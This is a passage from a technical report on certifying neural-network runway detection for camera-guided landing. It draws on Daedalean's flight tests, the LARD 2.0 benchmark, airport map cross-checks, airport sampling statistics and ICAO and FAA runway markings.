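Engineers would then test which features the network relies on. If it relies on a tertiary feature, they should change the training data or retrain the network. They can also learn from false detections. If the network mistakes a highway for a runway, cars and a central divider become signs that a detection is wrong.

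Balduzzi and colleagues tried two such tests, called saliency tests, on Daedalean's extractor. In one, they blurred an 8-by-8-pixel square of the 128-by-128 picture, ran the network again and recorded how far the calculated pose moved. They repeated this with the square in each position and drew a heat map of the results. The pose was most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and edge lines, and to the horizon. Blurring other parts made little difference.

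In the other test, they blurred whole regions and tracked the errors through an approach. If the network uses only the runway, blurring the runway should increase the errors about as much as blurring everything, and blurring the background should have little effect. An example they give fits this pattern.

These results count against the simplest form of the objection, that the network recognizes an airport by a nearby lake or hangar. They do not fully answer the objection, because the heat maps cover only one approach each at Brno in the Czech Republic, Buochs in Switzerland and an airfield in Florida, and the training data included other approaches to all three runways. The tests therefore show what the network used where it already worked well, but the errors that most need explaining were on unfamiliar runways.

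The horizon is also a less reliable cue than the runway's edges. It can help a network estimate the vanishing point, but it is not part of the runway, and in a valley the visible skyline may be a ridge well above the true horizon. A network that relied on the skyline could perform well in Florida but badly in the Alps.

Blurring also has weaknesses. It produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so a change in the output may be a reaction to the blur itself. It also roughly preserves the average color of whatever it covers. If the network depended on green surroundings, blurred grass would still be green and the test might miss the dependence. This is a real concern because desert was one of the gaps in Daedalean's data. Replacing the grass with sand in the picture would be a more direct test, but someone would have to suspect the grass first. Balduzzi and colleagues say that such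 methods give no certainty about how a network will perform beyond its training and validation data.

### Sampling the airports that qualify

Developers can also test for unnamed features without identifying them. They could test the network at a random sample of the airports that meet the stated parameters. The sample will tend to include unnamed features about as often as they occur among all qualifying airports. A sample of 14 airports has about an even chance of missing a feature found at one in twenty qualifying airports, but with 59 airports the chance falls below 5%. So if the network works at all 59, developers can say with 95% confidence that it would fail at fewer than one qualifying airport in twenty. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes 299 airports.

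This testing would be expensive, because each airport would need enough approaches, in enough kinds of light, to expose a problem. It would still cost far less than testing at 4,000 airports. Unlike a list of approved airports, it would also give the software an estimate of the risk at runways where nobody has tried the system. If the pilot is unconscious and the nearest listed runway is 50 minutes away, a 1% chance of a problem at a closer one may be well worth taking.

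Routine flights are harder to justify on those terms. If 4,000 airports qualify and the system makes errors at one in a hundred, 40 airports are affected, and nobody would know which ones. An airline serving one of them would encounter the error repeatedly, so it would need either a test at that airport or some way to catch the error during the approach.

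## The case for anchoring perception to an airport map

An airport map lets the system catch the error during the approach. The map gives the runway's position, and other navigation equipment gives a rough position for the aircraft, so software can calculate where the runway should appear in the camera's picture. The camera only has to confirm and refine that prediction. If the network reports a runway somewhere else, the system can reject the detection, even if nobody has tested the network at that airport or knows what caused the error.

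Regulators would examine the map and the check, and would not have to work out in advance which scenery confuses a network.

### What an airport map contains

An airport mapping database describes runways, taxiways, buildings and other features as points, lines and polygons, according to *Essential ArcGIS Aviation Airports vocabulary*, a glossary from the mapping-software company Esri. The database therefore stores a runway as an outline whose corners have surveyed coordinates.

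The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly wrote the main standard, known as DO-272 in the United States and ED-99 in Europe. It sets minimum requirements for the map's content and for how suppliers originate, publish and update it. EUROCAE lists the October 2015 edition as current and has another in draft. ARINC 816 defines a file format for loading the map into aircraft equipment. DO-200B covers how data is processed between the surveyor and the cockpit, where a copying or conversion mistake could corrupt a coordinate. EUROCAE (2025) already refers to DO-200B's successor, DO-200C.

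Airport maps have two quality levels, fine and medium, with different numerical limits on error. According to EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, the accuracy required by international rules mostly corresponds to the fine level. Authorities publish planned changes on shared dates every 28 days, and onboard databases usually follow the same cycle.

Landing by camera would be a new use for these maps. GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, describes their purpose as surface movement, training, charting and planning. Whether a runway is 30 or 32 meters wide makes no difference to a pilot checking which taxiway the aircraft is on, but it changes the result for a camera system that calculates distance from the runway's width.

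Daedalean's runway database is much simpler and easier to compile, but it has no taxiways, so it cannot show that a strip of pavement beside the runway is a taxiway.

### Searching where the runway should be

One way to use the map is as a prior, an expectation formed before the network looks at the picture. The software takes four steps:

1. It reads the runway's corners from the map and calculates where they are relative to the camera, using a rough aircraft position from satellite navigation.
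2. It rotates these positions to match the direction of the camera, using the aircraft's attitude from inertial sensors. Each corner is now *X* meters to the right of the camera's line of sight, *Y* meters below it and *Z* meters ahead.
3. It converts each corner to a point in the picture, *fX*/*Z* pixels to the right of the center and *fY*/*Z* pixels below it.
4. It joins the points into an outline and widens the outline to allow for errors in the position and attitude. The network searches only inside this area.

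*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses the same kind of projection to model how a runway appears to a camera.

The size of the search area depends more on errors in the aircraft's attitude than on errors in its position. In a sample scenario that Bougacha and colleagues give for LARD 2.0, pictures are 1,024 pixels square with a 60-degree field of view, which makes *f* about 887 pixels. From 3,000 meters away on a three-degree descent, a runway 45 meters wide and 3,000 meters long covers about 13 by 26 pixels. A sideways position error of 10 meters, the uncertainty that Balduzzi and colleagues assumed for GPS, moves the outline by 3 pixels. A heading error of one degree moves it by 15 pixels, more than the runway's width in the picture. With an 18-pixel margin on every side to allow for both errors, the search area is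 still about 0.3% of the picture, which leaves out most of the roads and rivers that could mislead the network.

An airport map has limited benefit because it helps only to find the runway. Daedalean's extractor, which measures the runway's geometry afterwards, made larger errors on unfamiliar runways, and using a map to crop the image better would not necessarily correct them.

Software can also store pictures of the expected view. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a system that uses reference images from a flight simulator, taken along the ideal approach path. People marked the runway landmarks on each image by hand. In flight, the software compares each camera picture with only the last reference image that matched best and the next two in the sequence. This keeps the search very narrow, but stored pictures also contain grass, shadows and buildings,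 so they may no longer match when the fields turn brown, whereas a map containing only coordinates remains correct.

### Checking what the network found

The software can also use the map to check the network's detections. The network first searches the whole picture without using the map. The software then projects the mapped runway edges into the picture, measures how far they are from the edges the network found, and rejects the detection if the gap exceeds a limit.

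Balduzzi and colleagues consider an independent check essential if nobody is watching the landing, because undetected wrong guidance could steer the aircraft into the ground. They therefore require a monitor that compares the guidance with other sensor data.

The limit must allow for ordinary errors in the aircraft's position and attitude, or the check would reject correct detections. If the position may be wrong by *e* meters and the heading by an angle *a*, the limit at distance *Z* must be at least

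*e* + *Z* tan *a*

With values of 10 meters and one degree, this comes to 62 meters when the distance is 3,000 meters and 20 meters when it is 0.3 nautical miles, where Daedalean's guidance ends. The check therefore gets stricter as the aircraft descends.

Such a check works well against false detections far from any runway. While cruising between airports in Florida, Daedalean's test system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. Comparing the detection with a map would have exposed the mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues say that once the system matches detections to its database, false ones can occur only close to a real runway. A taxiway 50 meters from the runway, for example, could still pass the check at long range.

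Small measurement errors would also pass the check. If the runway is 13 pixels wide in the picture, measuring it one pixel too wide or too narrow changes the calculated distance by more than 200 meters at a range of 3,000 meters. A one-pixel error would pass because the limit of 62 meters corresponds to 18 pixels.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, measured the position error of their system, which pairs the four runway corners found by a network with the corners' known coordinates, then solves for the aircraft's position. On 1,000 LARD 2.0 images, the median error was 5.9% of the distance, or about 200 meters. With the correct corners from the image labels, it was still 2.2%, or about 70 meters. Even with exact ground coordinates, an error of a fraction of a pixel in the corners' image positions would be enough to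 explain the smaller figure.

A cross-check also cannot locate a runway that the network missed. If a network does not recognize desert runways, the map may prevent the system from guiding an aircraft toward a desert road, but the crew still gets no guidance. A pilot who can see the runway can land without guidance, but if the pilot has collapsed, having none could be as dangerous as having the wrong guidance.

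### When the stored width is wrong

Using a map also introduces the map's own errors. Let *W* be the true width of the runway and *W*′ the width in the database. From *W*′ and the runway's width in the picture, *w*, the system calculates a distance of

*Z*′ = *fW*′/*w* = *Z* × *W*′/*W*

If the database lists a 32-meter-wide runway as 30 meters wide, every distance comes out 6.25% too short, because 30/32 is 0.9375. At a true distance of 2 nautical miles (3,704 meters), the system reports 3,472 meters, which is about 230 meters short.

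Height and sideways offset shrink by the same percentage, so the angle from the threshold up to the aircraft does not change. The angle on Daedalean's display changes slightly, because the planned path meets the ground 1,000 meters beyond the threshold and that distance does not shrink. For an aircraft on a three-degree path, the display would show 2.96 degrees, a difference too small to affect the approach.

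In Daedalean's flight tests at Vero Beach, Florida, the system slightly underestimated both distance and height on the first approach to runway 12R, which is 32 meters wide, but the glide angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the distance and height errors to a slightly wrong runway width in the database. Earlier that day, a wrong runway size had caused the same kinds of errors on two approaches to the parallel runway, 12L.

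A wrong runway width in the database makes the distance estimate off by the same percentage throughout the approach but leaves the angle correct. At Vero Beach, an observer could easily have mistaken this error for the network struggling at an unfamiliar airport, since none of the training images came from there. An operator could check for this pattern by comparing the camera's distance with the satellite distance on several approaches, then correct the database.

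The direction of the error matters near the ground. If the width in the database is too small, the aircraft seems lower than it is. If the database listed the same runway as 34 meters wide, the calculated height would be about 6% too great, and a system that used it to time the flare would start too late. Daedalean's guidance stops well before that point, but a system that guides an aircraft to touchdown would need a more accurate width or another source of height, such as a radio altimeter.

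### Coordinates that do not match the runway

To build LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started with an open database of the runway corners of every airport in the world. The corners were usually wrong by a few meters, and sometimes by more where maintenance crews had repainted the markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned. Correcting the coordinates once was not enough, because the same coordinates could fall in slightly different places in Google Earth, Bing Maps and the flight simulators.

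They therefore recalibrated the runways separately for each image source. They generated a picture from directly above each threshold and discarded those in which the runway or its threshold markings were not visible. A network trained on 500 hand-labeled pictures then found the threshold stripes, whose lower corners mark the corners of the runway. They calculated the coordinates of these corners from the known position of the virtual camera.

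The mismatch between image sources is partly an artifact of simulation, since a real aircraft flies over only one version of the airport. Repainting also affects real approaches, though, and the effect of a few meters of error depends on how the system uses the map. An error of 3 meters makes little difference in a cross-check with a limit of 62 meters. But if the map misplaces one edge of a 45-meter-wide runway by 3 meters, the mapped width is wrong by almost 7%, and any distance the system calculates from that width will be wrong by a similar percentage.

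A map can also go out of date between updates. An airport may repaint a runway to a narrower width before the new data reach the aircraft, or close the runway at such short notice that the map still shows it as open. In the second case, the camera image would match the map even though the runway is closed.

### Depending on satellites again

Landing cameras are attractive partly because they can work when satellite navigation does not. Satellite signals are weak, and an attacker can jam them or transmit false ones (spoofing). The FAA and Daedalean wanted to find out whether a camera could serve as a backup in such cases. If the camera system needs a satellite position to select the area to search, it is no longer fully independent of satellite navigation.

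Suppose that the satellite position and the camera each go dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000, independently of each other. Both would go wrong together on one approach in 100 million. But if the satellite position determines where the camera looks, one false position could make both wrong, and in the worst case the risk of both going wrong together would be close to one in 10,000.

A false position signal is more dangerous when the network uses the map as a prior than when it uses the map as a cross-check. If the signal shifts the aircraft's calculated position 300 meters to one side, the projected runway moves by about 89 pixels at a range of 3,000 meters. A network that searches within an 18-pixel margin will miss the real runway and may choose something else inside the search area. With a cross-check, the network can still find the real runway, and the disagreement with the map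 warns the crew that something is wrong. The disagreement does not show which source to trust, so an aircraft with no pilot would need a third source or would have to abandon the approach.

Daedalean's test system stayed mostly independent of GPS by using it only to help select the runway before the landing began, then calculating its position from the pictures and the stored runway data. An inertial system could also supply the rough position for a while after satellite signals failed. If it drifted by one nautical mile an hour, the error would grow by about 30 meters a minute, so the limit would have to widen and the check would gradually become less useful. The cheaper sensors in many small aircraft drift much faster.

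### Airfields without a good map

The airports that most need a camera system may be the least likely to have a detailed map. *Quality of Data*, from Poland's air navigation agency (PANSA), describes a digital map service whose data must meet European Union rules. Such maps are most useful at large airports with complicated taxiways, so a small airport with one runway and no ILS has less reason to pay for a survey.

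The open database behind LARD 2.0, by contrast, covers small airfields but lacks accuracy. Overhead imagery could help fill the gap without a visit to each airfield. If an image is out of place by a few meters, both edges of the runway shift together, so the measured runway width may still be accurate enough to calculate distance. Someone would still have to verify the measurements before an aircraft relied on them, and then keep them up to date.

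### Where the three answers part

The choice between an approved-airport list, a parameter-based approval and map-anchored perception depends on four points:

- **Whether performance carries over to new airports.** If networks work nearly as well at airports absent from their training, testing every airport would add cost and little safety. If they do not, a parameter-based approval is hard to defend, and a map check would catch only the larger errors.
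- **Whether engineers can list the differences that matter.** A parameter-based approval depends on this, while airport tests and map checks can reveal some failures that nobody can explain.
- **Whether the system can notice that an airport is unfamiliar.** If it can reliably withhold guidance when its output is doubtful, regulators can allow it at untested airports with less risk. A map reveals detections in the wrong place, but noticing a poor measurement of the right runway takes other methods.
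- **How cheaply airports can be added.** A list requires test approaches, stated parameters may require only a look at published data, and a map needs a survey and regular updates.

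## Measured performance at airports held out from training

Two projects provide most of the evidence here on whether performance carries over to new airports. Daedalean used real photographs of only a few airports, while LARD 2.0 used only computer-generated images but covered about 130 unfamiliar airports. Daedalean's scores are also for a different task, measuring the runway's geometry, whereas the networks scored in LARD 2.0 only find the runway.

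### Errors on Daedalean's excluded runways

Daedalean tested the same network on familiar and unfamiliar runways. Balduzzi and colleagues published errors for all six numbers that the extractor outputs, using validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The table shows two of them, the threshold distance, which is the distance from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway, and the edge angle, which is the angle at which the runway's long edges converge in the image. Each pair gives the median error, then the 95th-percentile error.

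| Validation set | Threshold distance (pixels) | Edge angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs from training approaches | 1.6 / 18.3 | 0.4 / 1.8 |
| Synthetic images | 0.8 / 7.1 | 0.1 / 1.0 |
| New approaches to a known runway, Buochs | 1.1 / 31.9 | 0.5 / 2.0 |
| New approaches to a known runway, Valkaria (Florida) | 1.8 / 12.9 | 0.4 / 1.1 |
| New approaches to a known runway, Brno | 5.8 / 51.6 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
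| Runways excluded from training | 17.3 / 312.5 | 1.7 / 6.6 |

The typical threshold error was 17.3 pixels on unfamiliar runways and 1.6 pixels on random photographs, so a developer who checked only random photographs would have underestimated it by a factor of eleven. The 95% figure was 17 times as large on unfamiliar runways as on random photographs.

Random photographs are too easy a baseline, because the network had trained on nearly identical ones. New approaches to known runways are a fairer comparison because, like approaches to excluded runways, they differ from the training data in light and flight path. The median error on excluded runways was between 3 and 16 times as large as on these new approaches. The range is wide because the network did much worse at Brno than at the other two known runways, so training on a runway evidently doesn't guarantee small errors on the next visit.

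These scores come from one point in training, so a finished network might do better. The excluded set is also small, with about 2,000 images, equivalent to four full approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues do not say how many runways the images show.

### What the errors mean in meters

The pixel errors look worse than they are because a runway's two long edges are almost parallel in an image taken from far away. A slight error in their angle therefore moves the point where they meet a long way, sometimes far outside the crop. The threshold distance is measured from that point, so it has the same error. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the calculated position is fairly insensitive to most of the six numbers, but not to the edge angle. They wanted further analysis of the angle's larger errors on unfamiliar runways.

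The geometry shows why. For an aircraft on the centerline at height *h* above a runway of width *W*, the edges converge in the picture at an angle of

*φ* = 2 arctan(*W*/2*h*)

An aircraft on a three-degree descent, two nautical miles from the 23-meter-wide runway at Sebastian, is 194 meters up, and the runway's edges appear to converge at 6.8 degrees. If the crop keeps the picture's proportions, an error of 0.4 degrees, typical of random photographs, makes the calculated height wrong by about 12 meters. An error of 1.7 degrees, typical of runways excluded from training, makes it about 40 meters too low or 65 meters too high.

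Those are errors from a single picture, before the filter combines it with others. The filter can average out errors that vary from one picture to the next, but it assumes that they average zero. That assumption failed on the excluded runways, where the errors were more scattered and their medians were also offset from zero. If every picture of a runway makes the aircraft seem too high, combining more pictures will not correct the error.

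The finding that the network had memorized aspects of its training runways matters more than the size of its errors. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network generalized well to new pictures of known runways but needed further development for unknown ones. They suggested collecting data on more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more aggressively.

### The guarantee and the missing runway

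Balduzzi and colleagues also showed how a developer might turn validation scores into a guarantee about unseen runways. They divided each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, which puts all six numbers on a common scale, and calculated the average. They then asked how far this average could be from the true one. For independent test images and the very high confidence they chose, the margin is about

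5.7 × *σ* / √*n*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scaled errors and *n* is the number of images. With a cautious *σ* of 5 and a million images, the margin is 0.029. The measured average for the edge angle was 0.024, so the true one should lie between −0.005 and 0.053. Taken at face value, this means that the network has almost no systematic error in the edge angle.

Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that a hypothetical test set of a million images would give the same results as their validation set of about 12,000. For 12,000 images, the formula gives a margin roughly nine times as wide.

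They also left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were clearly biased, which would have shifted the calculated glide slope up or down. They thought the most likely cause was a shortage of training data. They disclosed the omission, and the calculation was only meant to illustrate a method. But the guarantee was supposed to cover arbitrary runways, including any that cause systematic errors, and the runway they removed was the best evidence that such runways exist.

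The formula would give too narrow a margin even with that runway included, because it treats every image as independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors on the training approaches stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. A 90-second approach with 540 images therefore provides about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Differences between runways are a bigger problem. Suppose each runway has its own constant offset, which varies between runways with standard deviation *s*, and each picture adds random noise with standard deviation *t*. With *n* pictures spread evenly over *R* runways, the variance of the average error is

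*s*²/*R* + *t*²/*n*

Adding more pictures of the same runways reduces only the second term. If *s* is 0.5 and there are 20 runways, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.11, almost four times the margin in the published guarantee.

Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take 20 people six weeks. The flying amounts to about 1,850 approaches. A developer could fly them all at 20 runways or fly six at each of about 300 airports. The labeling work would be the same either way, and the second option would require more travel but provide much stronger evidence about performance at new airports.

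### Seven approaches at Vero Beach

The flight tests included one airport that was new to the networks. On March 31, 2021, with FAA researchers observing, Daedalean's test aircraft made 18 approaches in Florida, seven of them at Vero Beach. The total excludes return landings at the aircraft's base in Melbourne.

On runway 12L, the system gave good guidance on two of four approaches. On the other two, it detected several runways, including the parallel one, and withheld guidance because it failed to identify the right one. On runway 12R, it worked on all three approaches, even though the sun was low and in the camera's view and the pilot turned sharply during one approach to test the system.

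The system did not always perform better at airports included in its training data. At Sebastian's runway 10, which had 25 training approaches, it performed well but briefly lost the runway during sharp maneuvers because the onboard computer was slow. At Sebastian's runway 23, which had two, it detected the runway later as the evening got darker, though always from more than one nautical mile away. At the end of the day, it could not detect the runway at Melbourne, which had four training approaches, but by then the light was well outside the system's limits.

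An appendix to the study makes the count less certain. It labels all nine approaches it shows from the second flight as Vero Beach 12R, but the main text places only three of them there. On two of the other six, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. According to the main text, the aircraft had moved on to Sebastian's runway 23 by then, so both failures probably happened there. If the appendix is right, the system gave wrong guidance twice at the unfamiliar airport, which is more serious than withholding guidance.

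Even if the approaches were independent, five successes in seven are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. All seven approaches were at one airport. Vero Beach is about 20 kilometers from Sebastian on the same flat coast, and Daedalean had collected more than 40 training approaches in the area. The flights show that the system could work at a new airport in a familiar landscape, but they are weak evidence about airports in mountains or deserts.

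The good guidance is consistent with the large errors on the excluded runways. Observers judged the system mainly by angles, which are easier to estimate than distance or height. Also, even if the system performed badly enough on one excluded runway for it to be left out of the guarantee, it may have performed much better on others. A test at a single new airport could easily miss the kind of runway where the system performs badly.

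### LARD 2.0 and its 130 unfamiliar airports

LARD 2.0 includes many more airports. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest and removed those with poor satellite images, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. For every runway, they placed a virtual camera at ten random positions in each of three distance bands, all within the study's operating limits. They rendered each view with Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. After quality checks, about 110,000 images remained.

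The training set covered about half the airports and the test set covered the other half, so no test runway had appeared in training. The main detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.967 when a box counted as correct at 50% overlap (mAP50). Its mAP was 0.812 at 75% overlap and 0.697 when averaged over a range of overlap requirements.

Average precision accounts for both missed runways and wrong boxes. A detector gives each box a confidence score. If the developer accepts boxes with lower scores, the detector finds more of the real runways (higher recall), but usually a larger share of its boxes are wrong (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.

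The 50% standard is loose for landing. A 45-meter-wide runway 3,000 meters away covers about 13 by 26 pixels in these images. If the detector draws a box of the right size but shifts it sideways by *d* pixels, the overlap score is

(13 − *d*) / (13 + *d*)

The overlap stays above 50% until the shift exceeds 4.3 pixels, or about 15 meters on the ground. For 75% overlap, the limit is 1.9 pixels. A box that passes the looser standard is good enough to crop the picture for a second network, particularly in a system like Daedalean's, which enlarges the box to three times its size. The high score therefore suggests that detectors can find runways at unfamiliar airports. It is not evidence of how accurately a second network would measure those runways, which is the step where Daedalean's errors occurred.

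A high average can also hide poor performance at a few airports. Suppose a detector found every runway at 126 airports, with no false detections, and none at the other four. If each airport contributed equally, it would also score about 0.97, as would a detector that missed 3% of the views at every airport. The first detector would be useless to anyone landing at those four airports, while the second would usually find the runway in the next picture after a miss. The pooled score that Bougacha and colleagues give does not distinguish between the two.

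Scores also depend on which runways the detector is expected to find. Many images show runways just outside the operating limits, for example because the aircraft is slightly too far to one side. Counting these runways as targets lowered the main detector's mAP50 from 0.967 to 0.908, with no change to the detector or the airports. A second detector, trained to find these runways as well, scored 0.967 on this wider task but only 0.870 on the narrower one, where detections of them counted as false. Comparisons between studies are unreliable unless the studies define the task in the same way.

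### Which airports are missing

The LARD 2.0 airports are not a random sample of those where a camera system might operate. They are busy airports, which usually have money for maintenance. Bougacha and colleagues also required threshold stripes, which excludes many small runways. During quality checks, they discarded images with badly degraded or missing markings, treating these as faults in the satellite imagery. Some may have been imagery faults, but worn paint can look similar in satellite images, so the checks could also have removed some of the hardest real runways.

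All the images show good weather, and none came from a camera on an aircraft. Daedalean's results are a reason for caution about synthetic scores. Its extractor's median threshold error on synthetic images was half that on random photographs from its training approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that the synthetic score did not indicate real-world performance.

The benchmark also lacks a baseline, because Bougacha and colleagues do not report the detector's score on new images of its training airports. If that score were 0.97, the detector would have done almost as well at unfamiliar airports as at its training airports. If it were 0.99, the shortfall from a perfect score would have been roughly three times as large at unfamiliar airports. Daedalean's study had a small sample, but it did compare performance at training and unfamiliar airports.

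### The same airports in different images

Bougacha and colleagues also used the five image sources to train eleven detectors with the same design and settings: one on each source alone, one on each combination of four sources, and one on all five. They then tested every detector on each source's renderings of the held-out airports.

The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports and poorly on images from every other source. The airports and camera positions were much the same across sources, so the problem was the look of the images. Bougacha and colleagues think the detector had overfitted to X-Plane's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS worked reasonably well on each other's images, because both sources drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but less well on the more three-dimensional scenes. Google Earth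 Studio, which combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source for training.

A high score on new airports can therefore hide a serious weakness if the training and test images come from the same software. Other public datasets share this risk, including BARS and the runway dataset published with the VALNet network, which consist entirely or mainly of X-Plane images. A high score on either is weak evidence that a network will perform well on real camera images, even if the test airports are new to it.

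The most encouraging results came from detectors trained on four sources and tested on the fifth. Both the airports and the style of image were new to them, much as they are for a network moved from simulation to a real aircraft. These detectors performed nearly as well as the one trained on all five sources, and much better than the typical single-source detector. Variety in the training images seems to help, although these detectors also trained on several times as many images as the single-source ones. It is still unclear whether real photographs differ from the five sources more than the sources differ from one another.

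The first version of LARD can be used to separate the effect of new airports from the effect of switching from synthetic to real images. Ducoffe and colleagues provided synthetic test images of 40 airports absent from training. They also collected 103 frames from real landing videos at 36 airports, and some of these frames show five runways that also appear in the synthetic training set. A network that did well on the synthetic test images but badly on the real frames of those five runways would have trouble with real images rather than with new airports.

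Ducoffe and colleagues published the data without detector scores. Other researchers have since used it. The team that built YOLO-RWY, a detector designed for runways, reported significant gains on both the synthetic and the real test images. The real images average fewer than three per airport, too few to show much about performance at individual airports.

### Counting airports instead of pictures

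If failures depend on the airport, the number of test airports limits what a developer can claim. The calculation that requires 299 airports for a 1% limit works for a test of any size. If a network works at all of *n* randomly chosen airports, the largest share of bad airports that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Random airports tested, no failures | Share of airports that could still fail | A test of this size |
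|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Daedalean's flights at Vero Beach |
| 40 | 7.2% | Synthetic test set in the first LARD |
| 130 | 2.3% | LARD 2.0 |
| 299 | 1.0% | |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | |

Paul and colleagues tested their network on 26,396 images of one simulated runway. These count as a single airport because the formula does not include the number of images.

The last column compares the tests only by size. None of them used a random sample of airports, and the pooled LARD 2.0 score does not show whether the detector worked at every one of the 130 airports. One failure among 130 randomly chosen airports would raise the limit from 2.3% to 3.6%, and four failures would raise it to 6.9%.

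The formula also assumes that testers would recognize a bad airport. If the network fails on one approach in 20 at such an airport, 20 independent approaches have a 64% chance of exposing the problem, and six have only a 26% chance. Dividing the limit by the chance of detection corrects for this. A clean result at 130 airports then rules out a share of bad airports above 3.6% with 20 approaches each, or above 8.6% with six. With a fixed number of flights, testing at more airports means flying fewer approaches at each. Ground-based simulation could supply more approaches, but it would help only with problems that the simulated images reproduce.

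Random selection may be the hardest requirement to meet. Developers tend to test where they have partners, permission and good weather, and Daedalean's flight-test airports were all close to its temporary base. A regulator could choose the test airports at random from all those that meet the stated parameters and keep their names secret until training was finished. The result would still apply only to airports that meet those parameters, so tests at large international airports would provide little evidence about performance at small airfields.

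Confirming a very low failure rate can require testing a large share of all airports. The 3,000 in the table assumes an unlimited supply of airports. If the system were meant for exactly 4,000, a limit of 0.1% would allow four bad ones, and a random sample would need about 2,100 airports, more than half of the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four.

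## Runway markings and geometry in different countries

The main international rules, in *Annex 14* (2022) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, make runway markings fairly uniform but leave much more freedom in the shape of the pavement. Most of the marking rules are standards, which a country must follow unless it notifies ICAO of a difference. Most of the rules on width, slope and paved shoulders are only recommendations. Developers could test at fewer airports if the rules made all runways alike.

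### ICAO and FAA paint compared

The American rules are in the FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020). They are mandatory only for projects that use federal grants or a federally approved passenger charge.

| Marking | ICAO | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Color | White | White |
| Runway number | Two digits (09), at least 9 m tall | No leading zero (9), about 18 m tall |
| Threshold stripes | 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 for widths of 18, 23, 30, 45 or 60 m; at least 30 m long | Same counts; 46 m long |
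| Start of aiming point | At least 150, 250, 300 or 400 m past the threshold, depending on runway length | Preferably 311 m past the threshold |
| Aiming-point bars, large runway | 45–60 m long, 6–10 m wide, 18–22.5 m apart | 46 m long, 9 m wide, 22 m apart |
| Touchdown-zone bars | Single bars, or bars split into stripes that show distance | Groups of three, two and one |
| Centerline, stripe plus gap | 50–75 m | 61 m |
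| Side stripes | 0.9 m wide, or 0.45 m on narrow runways | Same |

US threshold stripes closely match ICAO's because the FAA replaced its own pattern with ICAO's in 2010. British military airfields also use the ICAO layout, under *Regulatory Article 3514*.

Many of the remaining differences are too small to see for most of an approach. In the sample LARD 2.0 pictures, an American runway number is about two pixels tall at 0.3 nautical miles, and a minimum-size ICAO number is about one pixel tall. A missing zero therefore matters only to a system that reads the number and has a much sharper camera. The threshold stripes blur together until the aircraft is within about 1,550 meters, where a stripe and its gap cover two pixels.

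The differences matter more if a network uses the painted markings to judge distance, as Acubed's might. A stripe and gap together take up about 3.6 meters under ICAO rules and 3.5 meters under the FAA's, so a network that had learned the American spacing would place an ICAO runway about 3% too near. The aiming point could cause a larger error, because ICAO puts it at least 400 meters from the threshold on runways with at least 2,400 meters available for landing. A network that had learned a length of 311 meters there and used it for scale would underestimate its distance from the runway by at least 22%.

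American rules also make the aiming point a poor guide to runway width. On runways narrower than 46 meters, the width and spacing of the bars shrink in proportion to the runway. On a 21-meter runway, the bars are about 4 meters wide and 10 meters apart, so the bars and the gap between them take up the same fractions of the runway's width as on a runway twice as wide. The threshold stripes stay nearly the same size and change only in number, so counting them would reveal the width once the camera could tell them apart.

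### Visual, non-precision and precision runways

Two runways in the same country can differ more than two similar runways in different countries, because the paint depends on the type of approach. A visual runway has no straight-in instrument approach. A non-precision runway has one, but without the accuracy of a precision approach such as an ILS. The FAA sets these minimum markings for each type, and airports can add others:

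| Marking | Visual | Non-precision | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and centerline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centerline width | 30 cm | 45 cm | 90 cm |
| Threshold stripes | Only for faster aircraft or international airline service | Yes | Yes |
| Aiming point | Only on runways of at least 1,280 m that serve faster aircraft | Only on runways of at least 1,280 m | Yes |
| Touchdown-zone bars | No | No | Yes |
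| Side stripes | Only where some of the pavement may not be usable runway | Same as visual | Yes |

The two ends of one runway can have different classes of markings. A network might perform well when landing toward the east, where the runway has a full set of precision markings, but a change in wind could require landing toward the west, where the markings are much sparser. Tests should therefore report results for each runway direction separately.

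ICAO recently made the classes more alike by extending its standard for threshold stripes to every paved runway, effective November 27, 2025. The standard previously covered only paved instrument runways and longer visual ones for international airline flights. ICAO estimates in *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (2025) that airports will need one to two years to add missing markings. The change will bring more runways within LARD's definition, which requires the stripes, but older satellite pictures of those runways will still lack them.

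### Differences that countries declare

A developer might look for every national variation in the differences that countries notify to ICAO. Countries are also supposed to publish the significant ones, and the FAA publishes the American list as *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures*. The missing zero departs from a standard, so a country must declare it.

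However, the declarations are an incomplete guide. According to ICAO, its governing bodies have repeatedly found that countries do not keep them sufficiently up to date. Countries also do not have to declare departures from recommendations, which include the slope limits and minimum widths. And where ICAO allows a choice, as it does for touchdown-zone bars, two countries can comply and still paint different patterns.

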